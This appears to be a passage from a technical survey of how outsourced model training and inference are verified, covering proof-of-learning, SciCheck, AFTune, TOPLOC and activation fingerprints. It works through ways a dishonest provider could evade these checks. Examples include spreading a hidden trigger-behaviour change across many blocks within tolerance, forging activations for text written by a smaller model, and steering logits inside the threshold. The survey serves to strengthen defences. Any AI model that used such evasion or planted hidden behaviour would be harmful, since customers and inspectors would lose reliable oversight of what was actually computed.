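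Checkpoints limit this growth, just as restarting from committed activations does within a network. A checkpoint stores the state the next step depends on: the weights, the optimizer's internal state (often running averages of past gradients) and the state of any random number generators. The checker loads one checkpoint, reruns the next 10 steps with the same batches and compares the result with the following checkpoint, so differences can accumulate over only 10 steps.

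### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a protocol for checking outsourced training and settling who owns a possibly stolen model. During training, the provider logs the following:

- The weights after every *k* steps.
- The training examples in each batch, identified by their position in the dataset.
- A signature of those examples, so that it can't substitute other data later.
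- The learning rate, the model's architecture and the other settings.

The provider encrypts the log so that only the checker can read it, then signs and publishes it.

The checker first examines the starting weights, because a thief could present a stolen model as a lucky random start. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how well a set of numbers fits a given distribution. In an experiment with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the weights failed the test at the 1% level after an average of seven training steps, when the model was barely better than guessing. If a run starts from an existing model, that model needs its own log.

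For each epoch (one pass through the training data), the checker then reruns the *Q* segments of *k* steps over which the weights moved furthest. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest updates tend to be small, while a fake log would probably contain a large jump. The checker starts each segment from the logged weights, repeats the *k* steps with the logged batches and accepts the segment if the distance between the resulting weights and the next logged weights is at most δ. If an epoch has 390 steps, *k* is 39 and *Q* is 1, the checker repeats a tenth of the training.

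#### How far honest reruns drift

To put δ on a meaningful scale, Jia and colleagues measured the distance between two trained models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batch orders. They then divided the errors of honest reruns by this reference distance. The table gives the largest error for ResNet-20 trained for 200 epochs (78,000 steps) on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images.

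| What the checker reran | Error, as a share of the reference distance |
|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 |

The full reruns used the same starting weights and batches as the original run, yet they ended almost as far from it as an unrelated model would. A threshold loose enough to accept them would accept almost any model with that architecture trained on that data. Deterministic operations reduced the error for ResNet-20, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They didn't reduce the error for ResNet-50, a larger network trained on a harder task.

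The one-step error is small enough to set a threshold well above it, but checking single steps requires saving the weights after every step. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which take up about 1 megabyte in FP32. Saving them after each of the 78,000 steps would take about 84 gigabytes, compared with about 0.2 gigabytes for one checkpoint per epoch. Jia and colleagues found that the error over a whole epoch was still smaller than that of the full deterministic run, and concluded that one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers save anyway, was enough.

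### What later papers concluded about the threshold

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. Zhang and colleagues disputed this in 2022 with logs that passed the check but took less computation. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues replied that those logs passed only when the check was loose, with 100 steps between checkpoints and a threshold that let the weights differ by 10%. Tighter settings would stop them. But Fang and colleagues also showed that proof-of-learning had deeper problems, and that cheats could defeat it under many settings with even less computation. Jia and all six co-authors of the original proposal worked on this paper.

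The constant δ is part of the problem, because the noise in a step depends on the weights, settings, hardware and software. A threshold large enough for the noisiest step is too large for quieter ones. The original analysis assumed that the noise in every step comes from the same distribution, so one threshold would suit the whole run.

Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, each step has a smallest threshold that accepts a given share of honest reruns and, if the fakes follow some fixed distribution, a largest threshold that keeps the share of accepted fakes below a given limit. Suppose accepting 99% of honest reruns of one step requires a threshold of at least 0.004, and accepting fewer than 1% of fakes requires one of at most 0.003. Then no threshold does both. If the minimum were 0.003 and the maximum 0.004, any threshold in that range would work. The proof doesn't show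 how to find these values, which would require an accurate model of the noise. Fang and colleagues call this an open problem.

They also found that the checked segments may not represent the rest. If the checker selects segments by how far the weights moved, the provider has some control over which ones it reruns, and an invalid run can contain valid segments. The checker can remove that control by drawing segments at random after the provider has committed to them.

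### Tighter thresholds

Fang and colleagues suggest making the threshold proportional to the size of the update. If *g* is the provider's update and *g′* the checker's, the segment passes when the distance between them is less than α times the length of the shorter one. This also limits the angle between them to 60 degrees at α = 1, which is a generous allowance for rounding, and to about 6 degrees at α = 0.1. In their tests, α = 1 was enough to reject every fake known at the time, but they don't claim that the rule is optimal.

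Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) set the threshold by measurement in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. In data forging, a model's owner uses a false training log to claim that the model learned from different data, for example to hide the use of private records. They measured how much honest reruns differ for several kinds of network and argue that the threshold should be no larger than that difference. The existing forging methods they tested usually exceed this threshold by orders of magnitude, though a better method might come closer.

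Suliman and colleagues discuss a stricter position from Baluta and colleagues, who argue that a checker should accept no error because floating-point operations are deterministic. Suliman and colleagues agree that this is possible when the checker has the original hardware and software, and perhaps necessary for medical data, but say that it is often impractical otherwise.

#### Calibrating on the checker's own run

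Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, applied a measured threshold to complete training runs. The provider commits to its checkpoints after each epoch, and the checker reruns 10 random segments of 50 steps. The error of a segment is

(distance between the rerun's end and the committed end) / (distance the rerun moved from the start)

If the rerun moves the weights by 2 and ends 0.1 from the committed weights, the error is 0.1/2 = 0.05. If the provider skipped the segment and committed the same weights at both ends, the error is 1. To set the tolerance, the checker trains its own model, reruns segments of that training and multiplies the largest error by 10.

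Nguyen and colleagues tested three small networks with up to 500,000 weights. For the convolutional network, which classifies photos of cats and dogs, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 between checkers. The tolerance includes a safety factor of 10, so the largest honest error ranged from 0.005 to 0.084. For this network, 3% of honest runs failed the rerun check, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the variation in tolerance. A loose tolerance can also let fraud through. In one dishonest run, the provider computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below that checker's tolerance of 0.65.

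The checks took less than 1.5 seconds per run, but the checker's own training run brought the total computation to 1.5–2.3 times that of retraining the model. The computation for the checker's training run could be spread over many runs if the same checker judged many runs of one design.

### AFTune's blocks of layers and steps

The weights of a large model may not fit on the checker's machine, and a company may not want to reveal them. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed AFTune for this situation in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. A customer sends data and settings to a provider, which fine-tunes its own secret model by training it further on that data. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, on the provider's premises checks the training and returns only the verdict. The customer can confirm remotely which program the enclave is running.

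Training entirely inside an enclave would make a later check unnecessary, but it is slow. Training ViT-Large, an image model, on 2,048 examples took 211 seconds inside the enclave and 7 seconds on a GPU. The enclave in the tests also had only 16 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model in BF16.

AFTune therefore divides the work into blocks, each covering a few consecutive layers over a few consecutive steps. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and training it on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps. With 4 layers and 16 steps per block, this gives an 8 by 8 grid of 64 blocks.

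A block depends on the rest of the training only through its boundaries. At every step, it receives activations from the layers below and gradients from the layers above. The provider saves all activations and gradients that enter or leave the block, along with the weights and optimizer state at its first and last steps, and sends the customer a hash of each. Neighbouring blocks share a boundary, so one hash of each shared value serves both.

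After the customer chooses a block, the enclave proceeds as follows.

1. It loads the weights and optimizer state from the start of the block and checks their hashes.
2. For each step, it loads the activations that enter the block, runs the layers forward and compares the result with the recorded output.
3. It loads the gradients that enter from above, runs the backward pass and compares the gradients that leave the block.
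4. It updates the weights and compares them with the ones the provider committed to.

The hashes must match exactly, because they are used only to check that the provider hasn't changed its files. The recomputed numbers need to match only within a tolerance τ on the relative error, which is the Euclidean length of the difference between the recorded and recomputed lists, divided by that of the recorded list. If the recorded output is (3.00, 4.00) and the enclave gets (3.01, 3.99), the difference has length 0.014 and the recorded list has length 5, so the relative error is about 0.003. Jin and colleagues say that τ should depend on the number format but give no value for it.

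The provider computes all the hashes itself, so a matching hash doesn't show that a block's inputs were right. A block gets its activations from the block below, its gradients from the block above, and its weights from the block before it in time, so checking its inputs depends on checking those blocks. This chain ends at the customer's own data and a hash of the base model that the provider published before the contract, neither of which the provider can choose for this customer.

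#### Overhead

The table shows the smallest and largest blocks that Jin and colleagues tested for each model using stochastic gradient descent. DINOv2-Giant and ViT-Large are image models.

| Model | Layers × steps in a block | Extra training time | Storage for 2,048 examples | Enclave time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
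| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| DINOv2-Giant | 4 × 4 | 83% | 35 GB | 9 s |
| DINOv2-Giant | 16 × 16 | 25% | 10 GB | 74 s |
| ViT-Large | 8 × 4 | 71% | 6.5 GB | 9 s |
| ViT-Large | 16 × 16 | 26% | 2.3 GB | 22 s |

AdamW, an optimizer that keeps two extra numbers per weight, raised the extra training time for Llama from 21% to 33% with blocks of 4 layers by 8 steps.

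Storage may be the bigger obstacle. At the lowest rate for Llama, fine-tuning on 100,000 examples would produce about 6.4 terabytes of records. Checking all 64 blocks of the Llama run would also take about 80 minutes of enclave time, for a job that takes about a minute without auditing, although several enclaves could share the work.

Customers would normally check a sample of blocks, and the chance of detecting fraud depends on how many blocks it affects. For Llama, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of blocks has an 87% chance of catching a provider who skipped a quarter of the steps. Changing a tenth of the weights at a single step may affect only one block, in which case checking half of all blocks has only a 50% chance of catching it. The customer should preferably choose the blocks after training ends, because the provider can see when the enclave is working and might learn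 which blocks the customer tends to check.

To save space, the provider can store the weights at only some of the block boundaries and recreate the others by rerunning training from the last saved copy. The recreated weights must be bit-for-bit identical to the originals for their hash to match the committed one. An honest provider that has since changed its GPUs or software would probably fail this test, however large τ is.

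#### Rerun errors and false alarms

Jin and colleagues trained the models in BF16 on one type of GPU and compared the results with reruns on an Intel processor. The errors in the weights were small and grew with the number of layers and the number of steps per block, as the growth calculation predicts.

Jin and colleagues argue that false alarms are impossible for most kinds of fraud, because a missing block or altered data breaks a hash, and only a check for altered weights needs a numerical comparison. But the enclave runs that comparison on every block it checks, whatever fraud the customer suspects, so an honest provider risks a false alarm each time. They consider a false alarm unlikely because the errors in honest runs were so small, but they don't report a measured rate, and one pair of processors is little basis for predicting how others would behave.

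The measured error also depends on what it is divided by. SciCheck divides it by how far the weights moved, whereas AFTune's accuracy tests divide it by the size of the weights. Suppose a weight vector has norm 100, a block of training moves it by 0.05, and the rerun ends 0.02 from the committed result. The error is 0.4 by SciCheck's measure and 0.0002 by AFTune's. Fine-tuning usually moves weights very little, so under AFTune's measure a τ that looks strict could allow an error larger than the entire change the customer paid for.

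#### The test of parameter poisoning

A malicious provider might alter the weights slightly to give the model a hidden behaviour and hope that the alteration passes as rounding error. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the weights that would make the model either misbehave only on inputs containing a trigger or answer a chosen input wrongly. They let the change affect all the weights at once and required it to work on only one example. Both choices should make a smaller change sufficient.

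In all four models, the changes that worked were orders of magnitude larger than the errors from honest reruns in BF16, so a threshold between the two would catch them if the customer checked the affected block. For activations during inference, however, Jin and colleagues found that BF16 errors were too large for a reliable check.

They call the sizes they found a lower bound, but a search can show only that changes of those sizes work, and a better search might find smaller ones. The test also compares the whole change with the tolerance of a single block, so it doesn't cover a provider that makes the change gradually over many blocks.

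### From acceptable segments to an acceptable run

The reasoning that lets a checker accept a training run because its segments pass starts from two premises.

1. Each segment ends within the threshold of what an honest rerun gives from the same committed start.
2. The segments join up. Each one starts from exactly the state in which the previous one ended, the first starts from the agreed weights, and the last ends with the model the provider delivered.

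From these, the checker concludes that the delivered model is acceptable.

Sampling supports the first premise only with some probability, because the checker doesn't rerun every segment. The checker can test the second premise just by comparing hashes, because both sides of a join should be the same file. AFTune builds this check in through its shared boundaries. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their protocol doesn't yet require the check, so a provider could commit segments from one run and deliver the model from another.

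Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the small deviations also stay small when added together. TAO has the same gap when a provider spreads a deviation over many operators, but deviations can accumulate over far more steps in training.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the threshold is 0.001, in units of the reference distance between unrelated runs. Ordinary rounding shifts each segment by 0.0003 in a random direction. A dishonest provider adds a shift of 0.0009 to every segment, always in the same direction. In a model with many thousands of weights, the random shift is almost perpendicular to the added one, so the checker measures √(0.0009² + 0.0003²), or about 0.00095, and every segment passes.

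If later training neither magnifies nor shrinks these shifts, they add up as follows.

| Segments | Total from honest rounding | Total from the deliberate shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.9 |

The total honest deviation grows with the square root of the number of segments, as rounding errors do in a long sum, while the provider's deliberate shift grows in proportion to that number. After 1,000 segments, the provider has moved the model almost as far as two unrelated runs are from each other.

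Measurements by Jia and colleagues show that a limit on each step guarantees little. The threshold for a single step must exceed the honest error of 0.001, and the run has 78,000 steps. In the worst case, the permitted deviations add up to 78 times the distance between unrelated models.

Real training would change these totals. If it magnifies differences, an early shift grows. It can also shrink them, because later steps tend to move the weights back when a shift raises the loss on the training data. If each segment undid 1% of the accumulated shift, the total in the example would level off at about 0.09. But training doesn't correct a shift that leaves the loss unchanged, such as one that affects only the response to a phrase that never occurs in the training data. The poisoning test concerned hidden behaviour of this kind. If such behaviour needs a change 1,000 times as large as the honest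 error of a block, and the threshold is 3 times that error, the change is too large to hide in one block but could be spread over 334 successive blocks. The runs in the AFTune experiments were too short for this, with 16 successive blocks of 8 steps. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples would have about 780 blocks.

Checking more segments doesn't help, because they all pass. Nor does rerunning the whole training, since an honest rerun can end as far away as the dishonest model. A lower threshold would reject honest providers. Limiting the total drift in the example to 0.1 would require a threshold of 0.0001 per segment, a third of the honest rounding error. Srivastava and colleagues avoid the problem by making the rerun match the original exactly, so there is no tolerance to accumulate.

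A checker that has to use a tolerance could look at the directions of the deviations as well as their sizes. It would subtract its own final weights from the provider's for each segment it reruns and add the difference to a running total. After 100 segments in the example, the total would have a length of about 0.003 for an honest provider and 0.09 for the dishonest one, even though every segment passed. AFTune and SciCheck judge each segment separately, so they don't use this evidence. The test would need its own calibration, because an honest provider's rounding errors may also favor one direction when its GPU consistently groups sums differently from the checker's.

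## Whether cheaper computation can pass as the real thing

Most providers with a motive to cheat want to spend less, rather than to steer a model's weights in a chosen direction over many segments. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which tests whether a service runs the model it advertises, assumes a provider who minimises the cost of serving while avoiding detection. The least careful provider swaps the model without inspecting the traffic. A more careful one recognises known test prompts and sends them to the genuine model, and the most careful tries to reproduce the genuine model's answers.

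There is a simple argument that tolerance is safe against such a provider. Two honest runs do the same arithmetic in a different order, so they differ only by rounding. To save a substantial amount of computation, a provider must skip much of the arithmetic or use far fewer bits, which should change the activations much more. A threshold between these two sizes of difference would then accept honest runs and reject runs that cut computation.

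The argument assumes that saving a lot of computation causes a large deviation, and that the saving changes the numbers that the check compares. Neither is always true. Low precision can save a lot while deviating little, and text written by a small model can come with entirely correct activations.

### Substituted models and altered prompts

The separation is widest when the provider runs a different model. Ong and colleagues generated answers with one model and checked them with another, using Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B. In another test, the provider secretly added an instruction to the customer's prompt, and the checker replayed the answer with the original prompt. The table shows how many of the 128 exponents in a TOPLOC proof differed.

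| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed |
|---|---|
| The right model, on various GPUs and attention kernels | at most 28 |
| *TOPLOC's limit* | *38* |
| An added instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| An added instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| An added instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

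Separately trained networks generally have their largest activations at different positions, and at those positions the provider's polynomial gives arbitrary numbers. On average, about half an exponent per group should still match by chance, so 125 mismatches is close to what two unrelated models would produce.

These tests cover only crude substitutions. A provider who wanted to save money discreetly would choose a pruned or distilled version of the promised model, which might produce activations similar to the original's. Ong and colleagues list both as ways to cut costs but tested neither. They expect slight changes to a model's weights to be much harder to detect.

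Adding a hidden instruction to a prompt saves no computation, but an advertiser might pay for it. The check rejected every answer generated with an added instruction, even though some instructions were only four tokens long. In the closest case, however, 61 of the 128 exponents matched, so many of the largest activations can stay within the same power of two when the context changes. A smaller change would leave more exponents the same, and Ong and colleagues name minor prompt changes as another weak point.

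Baser and colleagues tested that weakness by swapping a name or an adjective in prompts and by adding noise to early layers. Across all their attacks, TOPLOC's detection accuracy was 82.59%, compared with 96.02% for their own scheme. The gap was widest when a provider approximated a block of layers instead of skipping it.

These results come from the designers of a rival scheme. They include a detection accuracy of 0% for directly comparing the last layer's activations, although the accompanying text calls that method a high-accuracy upper bound. TOPLOC's proof contains about 0.1% of the same numbers, so it shouldn't be able to detect what a direct comparison misses. The 0% may be a slip, but it is a reason to doubt the other figures.

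### Lower precision

Whether a check detects lower precision depends on the precision the checker uses. Ong and colleagues generated answers in FP32 and BF16 and checked each set in both formats, with separate thresholds for FP32. Only the BF16 answers checked in FP32 failed.

An FP32 mantissa has 16 more bits than a BF16 mantissa, so one BF16 step equals 65,536 FP32 steps. The checker fills the missing bits with zeros to compare the two. Rounding to the nearest BF16 value moves a number by up to 32,768 FP32 steps, and by about 16,000 on average. The smallest mean gap in the tests was 27,892, well above the limit of 256, while honest FP32 runs stayed below 181. A provider can't hide the difference by filling in random digits, because they would be about as far from the right ones as zeros are.

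If the customer pays for FP32 but checks in BF16, the check doesn't catch a provider that ran BF16 instead. FP32 runs had a mean gap of at most 4.4 BF16 steps and BF16 runs at most 6.3, both well under the limit of 10. The checker therefore has to compute at least as precisely as the contract requires.

Few commercial services offer FP32, so the more common fraud would be FP8 sold as BF16. An FP8 model usually still produces its final activations in BF16, so a checker can't detect it by looking for missing digits. The coarser arithmetic only adds noise, and honest BF16 runs are already noisy. Ong and colleagues could distinguish the two formats in preliminary experiments, but only by a small margin. They suspect that the check would be reliable only when both parties use the same device configuration and attention software, or when the checker sets a separate threshold for each answer. They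 did not test compressed KV caches.

Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy in detecting altered precision, while Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect quantization. Both can be right, because the 100% refers to FP32 and BF16, where the missing digits make the change detectable.

#### What activations reveal about quantization

Calibrating a fingerprint for each model gives much better results. The table shows how well Activation-DiFR, the random-projection fingerprint, detected two lower-precision setups of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest model Karvonen and colleagues tested. The strict AUC is again in brackets.

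| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 (0.67) | 0.92 (0.51) |
| 2 | 1.000 (0.99) | 0.95 (0.57) |
| 4 | 1.000 (1.00) | 0.98 (0.70) |
| 8 | 1.000 (1.00) | 0.998 (0.93) |
| 16 | 1.000 (1.00) | 1.000 (1.00) |

Detecting 4-bit weights takes two tokens by the ordinary measure and four by the strict one. Token-DiFR, which compares only the chosen tokens, needed hundreds.

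The strict figures deserve more weight than the ordinary ones. Karvonen and colleagues explain that their honest pool mixes several hardware setups while each faulty provider uses one, so a classifier can learn to recognise the hardware instead of the fault. With one token, the ordinary AUC for a wrong random seed was 0.85, although the seed affects only the choice of tokens, not how the model computes its activations. The strict AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

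Hardware also determines how much data the provider must send. The next table shows the bytes per token needed to reach a given strict AUC for an FP8 cache on the same model, when the checker judges 32 tokens at a time.

| Strict AUC | Activation-DiFR, A100 provider and H200 checker | TOPLOC, same GPUs | Activation-DiFR, both on H200 | TOPLOC, both on H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 7.25 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
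| 0.99 | 2 | 14.5 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.999 | 7.25 | 32 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 0.9999 | 30 | 54 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

At 0.999, moving the provider to an A100 multiplied the cost by 26 for Activation-DiFR and by 57 for TOPLOC. Choosing Activation-DiFR over TOPLOC reduced the cost by at most a factor of seven. Knowing the provider's GPU therefore matters more than using a better fingerprint.

These experiments did not include FP8 weights, which are a more attractive saving than an FP8 cache because they halve the size of a BF16 model. Karvonen and colleagues measured FP8 weights with Token-DiFR and found that they deviated slightly less than the cache did. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1% of tokens scored above 0.41 with FP8 weights, above 0.52 with the FP8 cache, and above 0.61 for an honest provider on an A100. No threshold on this measure accepts the honest provider and rejects the one using FP8 weights, although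 other features of the scores may separate them over longer batches.

#### Models that hide quantization better than others

The effect of 8-bit arithmetic also varies between models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports a test of whether a simple classifier of character sequences could tell quantized Llama 3 models from the originals by their text alone. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUC was 0.99 in 8 bits and 1.00 in 4 bits. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.45 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

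*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) found a similar exception using a richer signal. Its checker compares summaries released by the provider with summaries from the FP16 model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it often caught nearly all 8-bit versions of three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. But for Qwen-1.5B, it caught 11% on mathematics, 4% on code and 45% on general questions, so the detection rate for one model does not reliably predict the rate for another.

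### Skipped layers and imitated activations

Skipping a layer avoids all its arithmetic and adds no rounding error. The residual connection makes this easy because it already carries the layer's input forward unchanged. *A rigor-matched audit of periodic-step layer skipping for efficient llm inference* (2026) describes a skipped layer as a pass-through whose output is its input.

If a large activation is 12.0 and the skipped layer would have added 0.3, the provider's BF16 value is about five mantissa steps off, within TOPLOC's limits of 10 for the mean gap and 8 for the median. The proof would pass if all the large activations changed by this much and later layers didn't magnify the change. Real updates may be much larger, and these tests didn't measure how many layers a provider could drop before the proof failed.

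Skipping some layers may not change the answer. *RKSC* (2026), which proposes stopping early to speed up reasoning, had Qwen2.5-7B check reasoning steps for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It measured the entropy of the model's predictions, or how spread out the probabilities are, after each layer. Entropy changed by less than 0.04 nats after layer 19 of 28, and *RKSC* concludes that the last 34% of layers didn't affect the outcome and that a provider could safely skip them.

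Stable entropy is weak evidence for this, because entropy doesn't depend on which token is most likely. A model that gives A 70% and B 30% has the same entropy as one that gives A 30% and B 70%. The result also comes from only one model and one task. *Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026) warns that confidence-based rules for skipping layers can be unreliable on ambiguous inputs or inputs unlike those used to tune them. A provider who skips layers because they rarely matter is likely to do the most harm on the hardest questions.

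A provider could also train a small model to imitate the large one's final activations. Ong and colleagues consider this unlikely to work, because a small model that reliably reproduced the activations would be as capable as the large one. They say a small model might still match a large one that had too little training.

This argument would be sound if the imitation had to match every activation closely, but TOPLOC compares only the 128 largest activations in each group of tokens and tolerates 38 wrong exponents. An imitator could match the other 90 roughly and still produce poor text, since the remaining activations also affect the logits. It is an open question whether anyone could train such a model cheaply. A random projection would be harder to imitate because it mixes in all the activations. TAO's dispute game handles skipped layers differently, by requiring the provider to account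 for every operator in the committed graph.

### Text that the large model never wrote

A provider can pass an activation check with the least computation by writing the answer with a small model, then running the promised model once over the finished text to get the activations. Those activations are exactly right, even though the promised model didn't choose the words.

An activation fingerprint establishes what Karvonen and colleagues call *reconstructability*: the promised model, given this text, produces these activations. They contrast this with *generation authenticity*, meaning that the promised model's sampling procedure produced the text. Suppose the promised large model gives "Paris" a probability of 97% at some point and "Lyon" 1%, and a small substitute model writes "Lyon". The large model's activations for the text ending in "Lyon" are still well defined, and the checker will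 compute the same ones. Choosing such an unlikely token doesn't prove fraud either, because honest sampling picks a 1% token about once in a hundred times.

#### The honest version of the same trick

Many providers legitimately use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model evaluates them all in one pass. The software accepts each proposed token with a probability equal to the large model's probability for that token divided by the small model's, capped at 1. If it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model rates as more probable than the small model does, in proportion to the difference.

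Suppose the large model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while the small model gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. The software always accepts A and B when the small model proposes them, but accepts C only a third of the time, so it rejects 20% of proposed tokens. The small model's probabilities for A and B are each 10 points too low, so the software replaces each rejected token with A or B with equal chance. A then appears 50 + 10 = 60% of the time, B 20 + 10 = 30% and C 10%, which are the large model's own probabilities.

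*A rigor-matched audit* describes SWIFT, a system that applies the same rule to skipped layers. Its draft model is the full model with some layers left out. Because the full model tests every draft, skipping layers doesn't change the output distribution.

If a dishonest provider leaves out the rejection step, C appears 30% of the time in the example, three times as often as it should. The activations pass the check with or without that step. Detecting the fraud would require inspecting how the software chose the tokens, which Ong and colleagues leave out of scope.

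#### What the trick saves

Producing valid fingerprints for a finished text takes as much memory as generating the text with the correct model, but less computation. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that processing a finished text in one prefill pass is 3–5 times as fast as generating it. Their argument that forging activations is pointless, because a provider who runs a degraded model must still run the correct one with the same computation and memory, is therefore right only about memory.

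If a 70-billion-parameter model takes 100 units of time to write an answer, an 8-billion-parameter model would take 11, assuming time is proportional to model size. The table shows how long the fraud takes under three estimates of prefill speed.

| Cost of one prefill pass | Writing with the small model | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–33 (Karvonen and colleagues) | 11 | 31–44 | 56–69% |
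| 4 (Prime Intellect's large run) | 11 | 15 | 85% |
| 1 (Wang and colleagues) | 11 | 12 | 88% |

The last row uses the claim in *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for checking inference run on strangers' GPUs, that rechecking takes about 1% of the computation of inference. In the paper's formula, this percentage equals the prompt's share of all the tokens. It is 1% only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt, so the figure looks like a best case.

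Faster checking makes this fraud more profitable, because the provider forges the activations with the same fast pass that the checker uses. The provider still needs a machine with enough memory for the large model, but that machine could evaluate text generated by several others that hold only the small one.

The same trick defeats fingerprint tests for quantization. A provider can write the answer with 4-bit weights, evaluate it once in BF16 and send the fingerprints from the second run. Activation-DiFR can therefore detect quantization from two to four tokens only if the fingerprints come from the run that wrote the text. If the provider runs the extra pass, the checker has to rely on the tokens themselves, and needs hundreds of them to detect 4-bit weights.

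#### Connecting the tokens to the activations

Closing this gap requires also comparing the activations with the words. This is straightforward under greedy decoding, because the last layer's activations determine the logits. The chosen token must have the highest logit or one within rounding error of it, so "Lyon" would fail.

With random sampling, the checker also needs the random numbers the provider used. Token-DiFR provides this test for ordinary sampling, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with the activation fingerprint when an application needs the highest confidence.

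Honest speculative decoding complicates the test because a token can come from the draft, from a draw that replaces a rejected draft token, or from a bonus draw that the large model makes after accepting a whole draft. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record the source of each token. The checker would run both models over the finished text and calculate how likely each token was given its recorded source. They haven't tested this, and variants of speculative decoding with other acceptance rules would need their own versions. Until such checks exist, a provider who claims to use speculative decoding has a plausible explanation for tokens that fail the ordinary test.

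### When a saving that nobody detects matters

If a cheaper computation reproduces the final activations exactly, the customer's answer is no worse, because the logits depend only on those activations and so every possible next token has the same probability. Even if the activations differ slightly, the customer may get the same quality as from an honest provider using another type of GPU. Such a customer has suffered no clear harm apart from paying too much.

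This defence needs more evidence than a passed check. TOPLOC's fingerprint covers a small part of the activations, and a provider can forge it. Quality could also stay the same on average but fall on rare inputs, as might happen when a provider skips layers. The defence is strongest for the smallest savings, such as those from an FP8 cache, and for customers who judge the service by its answers.

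Whether undetected use of cheaper computation breaks the contract depends on what the provider promised. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using the deviation of an FP8 cache as the limit of what a customer will accept, while Guo and colleagues treat FP8 in place of BF16 as an attack. A provider who declares FP8 and charges accordingly cheats nobody, but one who sells it as BF16 has misdescribed the service even if every answer is good. If customers can't tell the difference, price competition will favour that provider over competitors who pay for the precision they advertise.

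Sometimes the promise itself is too vague to enforce. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied quantized model files that people download to run on their own machines. Their labels, such as "Q4_K_M", name a 4-bit format but not the format of every array in the file. For one small model, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild all 23 published versions from their labels and reproduced none. When they also used the exact format of each array, all 23 matched bit for bit. Two providers could therefore both honestly serve "the Q4_K_M version" and run different weights.

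Vagueness about the build environments also lets a cheat alter more weights undetected. For one model in a 4-bit format, Liu and Tsai measured how many randomly chosen weights someone could change by one step before the changes stood out from honest differences between builds. The limit was about 0.02% of the weights if the checker knew which pair of build environments was involved, and about 0.2%, or some two million weights, if it had to allow for five such pairs.

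Some checkers care about hidden computing capacity, not the quality of the answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) considers an agreement between rival nations to restrain AI development, in which inspectors from each nation monitor the others' servers. It warns that unverifiable rounding errors could let a server's owner covertly modify the software to hide additional computation. For example, an owner who declares BF16 but secretly serves in FP8 frees part of the hardware for undeclared work while giving users nearly the same text.

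## Whether a small deliberate deviation can change the answer

A provider who cuts costs doesn't care which way the errors push the answer, as long as nobody notices them. Another provider might want a particular answer, such as a shopping assistant recommending a sponsor's product or a screening model rejecting a certain applicant, and would spend extra computation to get it. That provider can run the right model at the right precision and then deliberately alter some activations, keeping every change within the threshold.

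Some schemes treat deliberate changes within the tolerance as harmless by definition. Chen and colleagues count any alteration that stays within VeriAttn's calibrated error budget as floating-point noise, not as an attack. Yao and colleagues justify this approach by arguing that neural networks are robust to small rounding differences and that what users see rarely depends on the exact bits.

1. Honest runs differ from each other by amounts up to the threshold.
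2. These differences almost never change the answer in a way that matters.
3. Therefore a deviation within the threshold almost never changes the answer in a way that matters.

The first two steps have good support, at least in FP32, but the third doesn't follow from them. Rounding errors aren't chosen to change the answer, so honest runs don't show what a deliberately chosen deviation could do.

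### Two deviations of the same size

Suppose a model using greedy decoding assigns logits of 12.40 to token A and 12.30 to token B. The check accepts deviations of up to 0.08 in each logit.

| Change to A | Change to B | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 12.40 | 12.30 | 0.10 |
| +0.08 | +0.08 | 12.48 | 12.38 | 0.10 |
| −0.08 | −0.08 | 12.32 | 12.22 | 0.10 |
| +0.08 | −0.08 | 12.48 | 12.22 | 0.26 |
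| −0.08 | +0.08 | 12.32 | 12.38 | −0.06 |

The four changes are the same size, so a check that measures only size can't distinguish them. Only the last one makes the model pick B. If rounding set the two signs at random, it would produce that change one time in four, but a provider who wants B can produce it every time.

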